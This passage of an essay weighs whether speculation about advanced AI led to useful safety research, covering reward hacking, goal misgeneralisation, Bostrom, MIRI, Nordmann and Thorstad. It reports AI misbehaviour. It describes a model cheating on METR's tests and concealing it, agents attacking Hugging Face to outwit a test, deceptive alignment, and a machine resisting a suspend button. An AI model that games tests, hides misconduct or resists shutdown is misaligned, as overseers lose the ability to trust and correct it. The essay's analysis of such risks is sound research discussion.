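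These conditions favour distant problems that resemble present ones. A danger that existed only in superhuman systems would not meet them, however serious it was, because researchers would have no smaller version to study. The conditions can help researchers decide where to start, but they are a poor guide to which problem is worst.

### How to tell a hit from a lucky guess

Speculation should count as a hit if it named a particular fault and its cause, the fault later appeared for that reason, and the warning led someone to do useful work they would not have done otherwise. The last requirement is the hardest to check because it depends on what researchers would have found without the warning. Speculation should count as a miss if the predicted fault fails to appear when the conditions for it hold, or if the work it prompted is no use on the systems people actually build.

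A prediction is a lucky guess if the event happens for a different reason than the one predicted. Steinhardt's 2015 essay put cyberattacks first in its list of possible catastrophes, describing a small group of people who use AI to seize cars and other devices connected to the internet. No such group was behind the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents were trying to outwit a test. As a prediction of that attack, his cyberattack entry was a lucky guess, though his separate entry on systems that pursue too narrow a goal comes closer.

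Nobody has a complete list of the problems that speculators have proposed since Good's paper, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The famous cases probably make speculation look more successful than it has been, because people remember the ideas that led to useful research.

### Reward hacking

Speculators and engineers can both claim to have identified reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the intended task. Speculators discussed an extreme form called wireheading, in which a machine takes control of the source of its own reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that a learning agent could use to distort its own perceptions, so that its rewards looked high while it achieved nothing in the outside world.

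Engineers had already run into reward hacking by accident. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* collects several cases, including an electronic circuit, reported in 2002, that a computer program designed by simulated evolution. The circuit was supposed to generate a regular signal, but it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. In a case reported in 2016, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course.

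Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew on both traditions. The group included Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They described five kinds of accident with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking.* It earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
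- *Limited oversight.* It must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, although its owners can't check every decision.
- *Unsafe exploration.* It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- *Unfamiliar surroundings.* It learned to clean offices, and now someone has put it in a factory.

None of this requires a superintelligence, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, published when the paper came out, described most earlier discussion as very hypothetical.

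But the same paper credits earlier informal writing on AI safety by two of its authors, one of them Christiano, with inspiring parts of it. It also notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied a few of the same issues at a more philosophical level. Speculation about powerful AI had helped some of the paper's authors find the problems, which they could then state without relying on that speculation.

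Engineers had already found reward hacking without the help of speculation, but in 2016 it was still an open question whether the odd cases had anything in common. Amodei and colleagues argued that the cases had general causes and were not just individual designers' mistakes. One cause is limited perception. A robot's camera shows only part of the office, so a reward based on what it sees will be imperfect. Another is rewarding a measure that only tracks the goal until it is rewarded. The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a good measure of how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, its best strategy is to pour it down the drain. Finally, any reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it.

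From these causes they inferred that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. An engineer who saw only separate bugs might have expected it to become rarer, as bugs usually do when a product matures. Speculation contributed more to this prediction than to the discovery of reward hacking.

A decade later, reward hacking had become common enough to spoil a measurement. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the set contains over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and that METR uses them to calculate the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It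 detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and its estimate of task length depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
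| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR trusts |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

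The result fits the 2016 prediction, but it is not a controlled test of whether capability causes cheating. METR warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Probably nobody needed a delusion box to discover this, since any company selling a coding agent in 2026 would have noticed that it cheated. But speculation can be credited with getting researchers to treat the cases as one subject earlier. It also gave them questions to test. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt says that one of Christiano's stories, in which AI systems build elaborate false fronts for their human supervisors, made him want to know how reward hacking depends on the quality of supervision. Researchers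 can measure, for example, how much more easily a neural network fools someone who has five seconds to think than someone who has two minutes or thirty, even if they don't believe the story.

Researchers have since drawn some of their problems from existing systems. Steinhardt and John Schulman, another author of the 2016 paper, helped revise the list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021). The paper presented its new roadmap as a response to emerging challenges, including those that recent large models had introduced.

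### Goals that differ from the training objective

Reward hacking exploits a flawed measure, but a system might also go wrong when the measure is exactly right. Speculation about this second problem clearly came before the experiments on it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes having a purpose from pursuing a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Training is also a search, for settings of a neural network that score well. The finished network is usually like the bottle cap, but it might run a search of its own, such as by comparing plans and choosing the one that best serves some goal. Programmers choose the training objective but not this internal goal, which is whatever goal happened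 to produce good scores on the training examples.

Their illustration is a maze in which every door is red. Training rewards an agent for reaching a door. A goal of reaching doors and a goal of reaching red things earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the intended one. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may go reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. The second outcome is worse than ordinary failure, because the agent's skill at getting through mazes now serves the wrong goal.

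Hubinger and colleagues also used an analogy with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They offered it as evocative and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Quintin Pope has since objected to a similar comparison. According to a summary of his *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, through a genome that governs how people learn, whereas researchers train the whole of an AI system directly. This weakens the analogy as evidence, but it does not affect the red doors argument, which needs only two goals that produce the same behavior in training.

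Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea by training agents in simple video games and then changing one feature of the game:

- *CoinRun.* The agent must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on competently to the end.
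- *A maze with cheese.* The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. With the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner.
- *A maze with two cues.* The agent learned to go to a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem (89% of the time, in a sample of 102).
- *Keys and chests.* The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worth nothing.

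The researchers needed a way to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first is that the agent acts as if to maximise some reward, and they averaged the probability of the path over the rewards it might be maximising. The second is that the agent is a device following a fixed rule, and they averaged over possible rules. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation when the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable than the second does. The calculation is feasible only in very simple settings, and they carried it out in a small grid world. For the games, they relied on identifying a plausible substitute goal, such as "move right".

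A raw score can hide the fault. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the same game and compared it with a baseline agent, which got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which could plausibly come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, its score of about 59% would suggest that the agent was going for the coin and often failing.

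Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin far more reliably when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in the maze with cheese, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In every case the researchers already knew which feature to vary, because they had designed the tests themselves. A company training a system on millions of varied tasks would have to guess which accidental regularities the system had picked up.

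This counts as a success under the tests set out above. The speculation described a fault and its cause, and Langosco and colleagues based their first maze on an idea of Hubinger's and the keys and chests on one of Matthew Barnett's. Machine-learning researchers already knew that models rely on unreliable features and fail when conditions change, as the name-recognition program did, and this is the sceptic's best objection. But earlier work had mostly studied systems that stopped doing anything sensible. An agent that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal is a distinct problem, and Langosco and colleagues say that no previous academic work had focused on it.

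However, the games match the earlier speculation only partly. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned with networks that explicitly search for ways to reach a goal. In the games, agents behaved as if they had the wrong goal, but a network without any internal search could also behave that way.

A more alarming version of the idea is deceptive alignment, in which a system would behave well during training and pursue another goal after its release. Steinhardt wrote that this struck him at first as "pretty crazy". He later discounted that reaction because it rested on things that AI was bad at in 2022 but might become good at, such as long-term planning. He still had other reasons for doubt. A system that really had the intended goal would do equally well in training, so training alone does not favour the deceptive one. A system might also learn what its trainers want before it can make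 long-term plans, and detailed stories about the future are nearly always wrong.

Steinhardt did not expect the deceptive alignment scenario to happen as written, but it made him more interested in supervising how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. It also made him more interested in whether larger models fail worse in unfamiliar conditions, though he noted that the evidence so far suggested the opposite. A commenter on the post objected that arguments at this level are too detached from real systems to be convincing. The objection is fair when applied to deceptive alignment as a forecast, but it is weaker when applied to the research questions Steinhardt drew from it.

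Evidence from the most capable models is more relevant but harder to interpret. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed some overt undesirable tendencies, including concealing misbehaviour. A tester who sees a model cheat can't easily tell whether it has acquired a goal of passing tests or is repeating something that its training happened to reward. METR was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It added that it might become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This applies the thought experiment's reasoning to an actual evaluation. If good behaviour can also be a bad sign, testers need evidence from inside the system or from the company's records before they can be reassured.

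### Does a helpful chatbot refute Bostrom?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that it would be very hard to give a machine human values. Someone who wanted the machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms a computer could process, and the machine might satisfy a crude definition in a way nobody wanted. In one of his examples, a machine whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

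Language models seem to have avoided this difficulty. Nobody wrote a definition of happiness for them, yet a model asked how to cheer up a friend will suggest a visit or a walk. Developers trained them on huge amounts of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers. Critics conclude that Bostrom overestimated the difficulty.

His defenders reply that the difficulty was always getting a machine to act on human values, since a superintelligence would obviously understand them. The book supports this reading. Bostrom expected that the machine might know what its makers had meant and still ignore it, because its goal was to produce the smiles, not to carry out their intentions.

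The quarrel persists because the book contains both claims. Bostrom was right that nobody would manage to write out a definition of human values, but this has mattered less than many of his readers expected, because learning from examples, which he had discussed as a possible solution, has worked well for ordinary requests. Nobody knows yet whether a very capable machine would act on what it understands. Helpful chatbots are some evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but in METR's tests a model that follows everyday instructions also used strategies that its tasks disallowed, which is some evidence that training does so unreliably. Critics can fairly ask what Bostrom's defenders would have expected to see by now if he had been wrong.

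Whether the worry led to useful work matters more to a practitioner, and the record there is better. Steinhardt's essay put learned values first among its research directions. Amodei and colleagues, drawing heavily on an informal essay by one of them, proposed that an agent could learn to predict its reward from a small number of human evaluations. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Companies later used the same basic method to make language models follow instructions. Researchers who worried about controlling powerful AI therefore helped create the behaviour that critics now cite against Bostrom.

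Good results of this kind do not excuse weak arguments. Ben Garfinkel is a research fellow at Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute. According to the institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he supports the growth of AI safety research but thinks the classic arguments received too little scrutiny, given that they had motivated millions of dollars in spending and many career changes. The dispute over *Superintelligence* supports his view, because more than a decade after publication the two sides still disagree about what the book predicted.

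### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI took a different approach from Steinhardt's. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk that its executive director gave at Google, starts with the simple task of filling a cauldron, then discusses the problem of a suspend button. A machine whose only goal is a full cauldron has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because it can't fill the cauldron while suspended. MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of agents that would show how to design a machine without this reason.

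It therefore studied simplified cases, such as those with unlimited computing power or a goal that is easy to specify, and hoped to generalise later. If a problem remains unsolved even with these simplifications, the obstacle must be a gap in understanding that faster computers will not close. The resulting papers covered subjects such as how to assign consistent probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and how programs with limited resources could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code.

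Researchers outside MIRI were polite about its agenda but did not align themselves with it. Steinhardt called it a big step in the right direction, though he did not necessarily endorse it. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that MIRI had not focused much on applications to modern machine learning, and contrasted this with their own experimental approach.

In December 2020, MIRI said that a separate set of research directions, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication because it thought AI alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It did not conclude that it had chosen the wrong questions. The theorems may be correct, and the questions may still matter for machines that don't yet exist, but the mathematical programme failed to make the systems of the 2020s safer.

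MIRI also contributed to the clearest success. It supported the work of Hubinger and colleagues, and one of their co-authors, Scott Garrabrant, had also worked on MIRI's mathematics of probability. Both lines of work began with similar worries about advanced AI. The red-door example led to experiments within two years because testing it required only a maze and an agent to train in it. The mathematics needed a long period of theoretical work before anyone could apply it to a real system, and by 2024 MIRI no longer expected to have enough time for that.

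## Is it sound to reason from a remote possibility to a present duty?

The researchers who looked for wrongly learned goals and those who worked on MIRI's mathematics both began by reasoning that machines far more capable than today's might appear one day, and that somebody should therefore start work now. The best-known critic of this kind of reasoning is Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany.

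Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) is about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. People in the field were debating immortality, machines that read thoughts, and abundance through molecular manufacturing. Nordmann criticised both those who welcomed these prospects and those who dreaded them, because both wrote as if the technology were already on its way. He accused them of faulty reasoning, of wasting a scarce resource, and of asking questions that make no sense. These charges do not apply equally well to AI.

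### The foreshortened conditional

Nordmann's name for the faulty reasoning is "foreshortening the conditional". The speaker starts with a technology that may never exist and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. Something merely possible in the first half of the sentence has become inevitable by the second. His most extreme example concerns ageing. Nordmann gives only its first and last lines, but a speaker needs something like the two in the middle to get from one to the other:

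1. *If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder.* Nordmann accepts this. It requires nothing of anyone today.
2. *Biomedical research might make this possible.* Perhaps so, but the speaker hasn't said how likely it is or how long it would take.
3. *Withholding immortality is murder.* The question in the first line has turned into an answer, with no argument in between.
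4. *So anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.* But a person who doubts that a treatment will ever exist is not withholding it from anybody.

Nordmann quotes nobody who argues in quite this way. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, comes closest. He saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. That is a claim about how good success would be, not how likely it is.

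Machine intelligence is another example in the same list. The argument is that if it gives machines ever greater agency, "we need to adjust our criminal codes to hold machines responsible". Changing "we need to" to "we would need to" corrects the reasoning. There is then no duty today, except perhaps to notice when machines begin to act on their own.

A common argument about the singularity has the same gap. In this argument, researchers should work on controlling AI systems now because those systems might one day improve themselves beyond human control. The conclusion may be right, but it needs further premises about how likely that loss of control is and whether work done today would help. Nordmann's objection identifies the gap without showing that it can't be filled. Steinhardt's 2015 essay supplied some of the missing premises for particular risks.

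Nordmann contrasts his examples with the claim that if current warming trends continue, the sea will submerge the Netherlands within a few decades. This claim also moves from a possible future to something alarming. But people responded by asking whether they had reason to believe the trends would continue and, if so, whether they could do anything to stop them, rather than by drawing up an ethics of life under water. Both questions concern the present and the past. Nordmann thinks foreshortening consists partly in skipping them, because only present conditions determine whether the "if" can come true.

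A debate about the legal rights of uploaded minds would concern a remote outcome of the singularity. Cunningham and colleagues studied a present process that could lead to one when they estimated how much AI already speeds up AI research. Nordmann had wanted checks of this kind. According to *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, he recommended that historians and statisticians assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth, and he supported a call for an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was possible.

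Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann paraphrased this as the claim that being unable to rule something out is sufficient reason to take it seriously. Anyone who followed that rule would have to prepare for everything. But in this passage Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which takes little effort. Twenty years later, informed estimates of when human-level AI will arrive start at 2027, and his advice looks better than Nordmann's description of the prospect as "incredible". Still, Bostrom gave little evidence for his advice in the passage Nordmann quotes, and later progress doesn't make his original argument stronger.

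### Scarce concern

Discussing a remote possibility may waste people's time even when the speaker is clear that it is only a possibility. Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. His example is a debate about machines controlled by thought, which drew attention away from deep-brain stimulation, a treatment already in use. Its electrodes can relieve tremors and severe depression when switched on, but they also affect a patient's mood.

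In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Twente, responded to a nanoethics book whose editors had argued that advanced nanotechnology deserved consideration even if it was remote, because it would be so disruptive. The editors thought it worse to be unprepared than to raise an irrelevant concern. Nordmann and Rip replied that discussing remote possibilities takes attention away from other issues. They thought ethicists were neglecting the monitoring of patients from a distance, for example, which was likely to change how doctors, patients and hospitals deal with one another. They also suspected that philosophers who discussed nanotechnology's most dramatic effects were lending credibility to its promoters, who were the first to ask for such discussions.

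The argument depends on the factual claim that concern about a distant subject reduces concern about a nearer one. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglected subjects but do not measure this effect, though experimenters have since tested the claim for AI. The argument also assumes that the two subjects are different. Work on reward hacking both helps present users and addresses worries about superintelligence, so the objection hardly applies to it.

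### Futures that nobody can judge

Nordmann also objects that some questions about a transformed humanity are unintelligible. He argues that people cannot imagine themselves as something other than they are, so they cannot judge whether the change would be an improvement. For example, nobody can tell whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and Nordmann wonders whether a crowd of them might start beating each other up. Enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with adjustable settings, where "smart" becomes "smarter" and "long" becomes "longer".

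This objection applies to one of the two prospects that Eden found under the name "singularity", in which humans merge with technology. It has little force against the other, in which software surpasses humans and endangers them. Someone who asks whether a machine might kill people, or might cheat on a test, is judging by values she already holds and doesn't have to imagine being anyone else.

Some philosophers reject the charge even where it seems to apply. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* describes David Gunkel's answer to colleagues who find the idea of robot rights unthinkable. He says that critical thinking should expose what makes an idea unthinkable, and that moral theories develop because people challenge what everyone takes for granted.

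Nordmann himself allowed a good deal of speculation. Philosophers have always used improbable stories, such as Descartes's demon who deceives us about everything we perceive. They take these stories seriously enough to learn from them, he wrote, but do "not take them seriously enough to believe them". Vinge's imprisoned fast thinker and the maze with red doors are thought experiments of this kind. Nordmann's critique is aimed at people who present such stories as foresight, and it gives no reason to avoid using them to find faults.

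### Nordmann on the singularity itself

A year later, Nordmann (2008) addressed the singularity directly in *Singular Simplicity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He denied that technological progress was accelerating. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%.

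This half of the essay is weaker. The result depends on which inventions one counts, and a reader replied with a very long list of changes since 1957. The same reader pointed out that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence for a singularity. The main question is whether people can build an AI that improves itself, and Nordmann hardly discussed it.

Nordmann's objection to extrapolation is better. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute through electrodes. By 2006 they could send 40, enough for five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop on such devices suggested that at a similar rate of progress the speed might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the number of bits was the wrong thing to project. Patients spelled out each letter by intense concentration, and getting faster at this would not lead to reading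 thoughts from a brain, because nobody knew how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain.

The arithmetic is also unreliable. Suppose a minute of speech contains 150 words of five letters each, or 6,000 bits at 8 bits a letter. If the speed keeps multiplying by twenty every four years, patients reach 6,000 bits a minute around 2013. If it keeps rising by the same number of bits each year, they reach only 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. Both projections fit the same two measurements, and neither gives the workshop's date.

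### The replies from Roache and Grunwald

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a red herring. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, and should not study a subject merely because it is current or likely to arise. She thought that restricting debate to credible scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. If an outcome is bad enough, preparing for it can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely.

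Roache can accept that attention is scarce, because she proposes a different rule for allocating it. The rule is a good one if people can apply it, but that may be difficult for a technology at an early stage. Risk is usually defined as probability multiplied by impact, and De Jong (2025) notes in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that the probabilities at that stage may be "sheer unknowns". De Jong nonetheless agrees that a vast potential impact may justify serious attention to an improbable scenario.

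Armin Grunwald took a middle position in a 2010 article and later developed it in a book chapter. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people first clarify what kind of knowledge it contains. A practitioner would therefore separate what she has measured from what she assumes and what she only imagines. But Grunwald also holds that reflecting on speculative material can never count as applied ethics. He places it in what he calls explorative philosophy, which can examine what a vision of the future means and what its believers take for granted. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a defence of speculation about computing technologies, likewise values it for raising questions that people might otherwise never ask.

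Grunwald therefore defends exploring remote possibilities, which Nordmann seemed to be attacking. But he concedes the point Nordmann cared most about, that such exploration alone does not establish what anyone should do.

De Jong adds that the right method changes as a technology matures. When little exists beyond promises, she recommends studying who makes them, what they assume, and who would bear the effects. Once the technology takes shape, people can usefully assess its consequences. By this reasoning, AI in 2026 calls for both methods. Researchers can study what autonomous coding agents do, but much of what they say about a mind thousands of times more intelligent than a human should still be studied as a promise.

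### What became of the nanotechnology futures

Almost twenty years later, the disputed predictions have largely not come true. Nobody has built a molecular factory that makes goods abundant, or conquered ageing. Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, distinguishes "normal" from "speculative" nanotechnology and reports that research has moved away from the speculative kind, though the field began with it. But the forecast that Nordmann mocked put molecular manufacturing 20 to 50 years away, which means 2027 at the earliest.

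Nordmann noted in 2007 that the toxicity of nanoparticles had finally given ethicists a genuine nanotechnological issue. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) look back on the nanotechnology debate to advise people starting on the ethics of quantum technologies. They conclude that early debates about a new technology often overstate its novelty, which can lead to speculation and misplaced effort, but they also warn against dismissing a real change as nothing new. Their conclusion about novelty supports Nordmann but is not independent of him, because Shelley-Egan worked on DEEPEN, a European project that urged ethicists to move away from speculative debate, and the paper draws on an account of the project's findings that Nordmann co-wrote.

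The forecast about brain implants did better than Nordmann expected. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, at best about half the pace of conversation. That is slower and later than the workshop's minutes suggested, but not absurdly so. Nordmann was right about the mechanism, though. The implants picked up signals for moving the mouth and throat rather than thoughts, so the patients had to try to speak.

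His example about machines and the criminal law has held up worst, because its "if" has largely come true. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, software with considerable agency did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The "then" still doesn't follow, because a company was running the agents, and lawmakers can hold a company responsible without putting a machine on trial. But thinking about responsibility for autonomous software beforehand, as a subgroup of the AAAI panel did in 2009, was worthwhile.

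Nordmann was mostly right about nanotechnology but too confident about AI. One field's disappointments are poor evidence about another's prospects, and showing that an inference is faulty doesn't show that its conclusion is false. To find out whether the singularity is credible, a critic has to examine the growth it would require.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that self-improving machines would then keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, but Bostrom thought it highly likely that the transition would take minutes, hours or days,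 or at most months or years.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- *The claim is extraordinary.* Sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that its advocates owe strong evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough.
- *Good ideas become harder to find.* A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Researchers catch the easy fish first.
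- *One bottleneck can hold up everything.* If engineers speed up nine tenths of a process without limit and cannot improve the rest, the whole becomes only ten times faster.
- *Physics and resources impose limits.* The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit overheats it.
- *Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.* The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

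Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by observing that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

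Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. He divides the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of making a further improvement, and the result is the rate at which intelligence grows. Suppose that the machines do the designing and that their effort is proportional to their intelligence, *I*. Everything then depends on how the difficulty changes:

| Difficulty of the next improvement | Growth rate is proportional to | Result |
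|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | *I* × *I* | Growth without limit in a finite time |
| Stays the same | *I* | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | A constant | Steady, linear growth |

Bostrom defended the first row by supposing that AI had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Thorstad answers that companies kept the doublings going only by spending vastly more, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Progress therefore became harder over the history that Bostrom cites.

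If Thorstad is right, people have less reason to pay for brain preservation in the hope that a benign singularity will soon produce a machine that can revive them. It is also less urgent for governments to adopt "windfall clauses", which would oblige AI companies to share enormous profits, though he still considers them important. The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, loses the premise that one system would improve too quickly for any rival to check it. Thorstad welcomes arguments for the danger that don't assume a singularity, but thinks they have more to prove. They must show how a less powerful system, emerging more slowly, could defeat everyone even when they had time to react.

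### The best reply to Thorstad

Thorstad's second reason, diminishing returns, is weaker than it looks. In his own example, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, yet chips kept improving exponentially because companies added researchers and money. Diminishing returns slow progress only if effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset them, and the intelligence explosion hypothesis is that AI would supply the extra effort. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so the dispute is about whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of further progress.

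Cunningham and colleagues measured roughly that and estimated it at about 0.6, where anything above 1 would sustain an acceleration. This supports Thorstad for now, but the estimate is uncertain and close enough to 1 that the question is still open. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to produce a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The obvious candidate now is the length of task that AI can complete, though METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable that measure can be.

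The stronger objection is that bottlenecks limit what greater intelligence can achieve. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chose better hypotheses, but its tests took just as long as any other agent's. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as on a computer. The simulation cannot prove that intelligence runs into this limit, because Luuk assumed that a more intelligent agent cannot design shorter tests or do without them. He also concedes that the bottleneck weakens in purely digital fields. Much AI research is digital, although large training runs still take time and chips.

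A practitioner can accept most of what Thorstad says and see reason to prepare. He disputes that AI will grow more intelligent by orders of magnitude, but thousands of copies of a system slightly better than the best human programmers might cause great harm without any further growth. In a footnote he sets aside weaker economic claims about AI as contentious but deserving serious consideration. He concludes only that nobody should place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis, which is compatible with giving it a chance of a few per cent.

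### When a small probability is enough

People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, so a duty to prepare does not require confidence that the event will happen. Expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, can help show whether a small chance is large enough to justify preparing. In the earlier example, a researcher with one free year could prevent ten harmful failures by working on present systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful project on self-improving AI would prevent 10,000. That project would need only a 0.1% chance of success to have the same expected value.

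Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance may think the matter settled, since 10% of 10,000 is 1,000. But the project succeeds only if several other things are also true:

- An intelligence explosion happens (10%).
- The fault then appears in the form she imagined (20%).
- Her work still applies to the systems of that time (10%).
- Nobody else would have solved the problem in time (25%).

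If each figure assumes that the conditions above it hold, multiplying them gives 0.05%, or five failures prevented on average, which is fewer than the present-day project would prevent. Stopping at the first line would make the same mistake as the foreshortened conditional. If she chose work that was twice as likely to remain applicable, the two projects would prevent equally many failures on average, and she wouldn't have to change her view of the singularity. Multiplying can also make a danger seem too unlikely, because a danger that could arise in several independent ways is more likely than any one of them.

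In practice, nobody has figures that precise. Suppose she asks two advisers about the project's overall chance of success, and one says 0.5% and the other 2%. She can then expect to prevent between 50 and 200 failures. The advisers disagree by a factor of four, but the distant project is the better choice anywhere in that range, so a small and uncertain probability is enough to justify choosing it.

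Now suppose one adviser says 0.001% and the other 2%. If she gives the optimistic adviser a 10% chance of being right, the average is about 0.2%, or twenty failures, and she should take the distant project. If she gives him a 2% chance, the average is about 0.04%, or four failures, and she should not. Her decision depends entirely on how far she trusts the optimistic adviser, and she has no evidence for choosing between 10% and 2%.

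She still has to spend the year on something, and a defender of Roache's position could fairly say that her best guess is better than no guess. That makes the distant project a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the optimist, but not a duty for a colleague who trusts him less. If a few weeks of measurement could narrow the range, as the Dutch example suggests, she should measure first and then commit the rest of the year.

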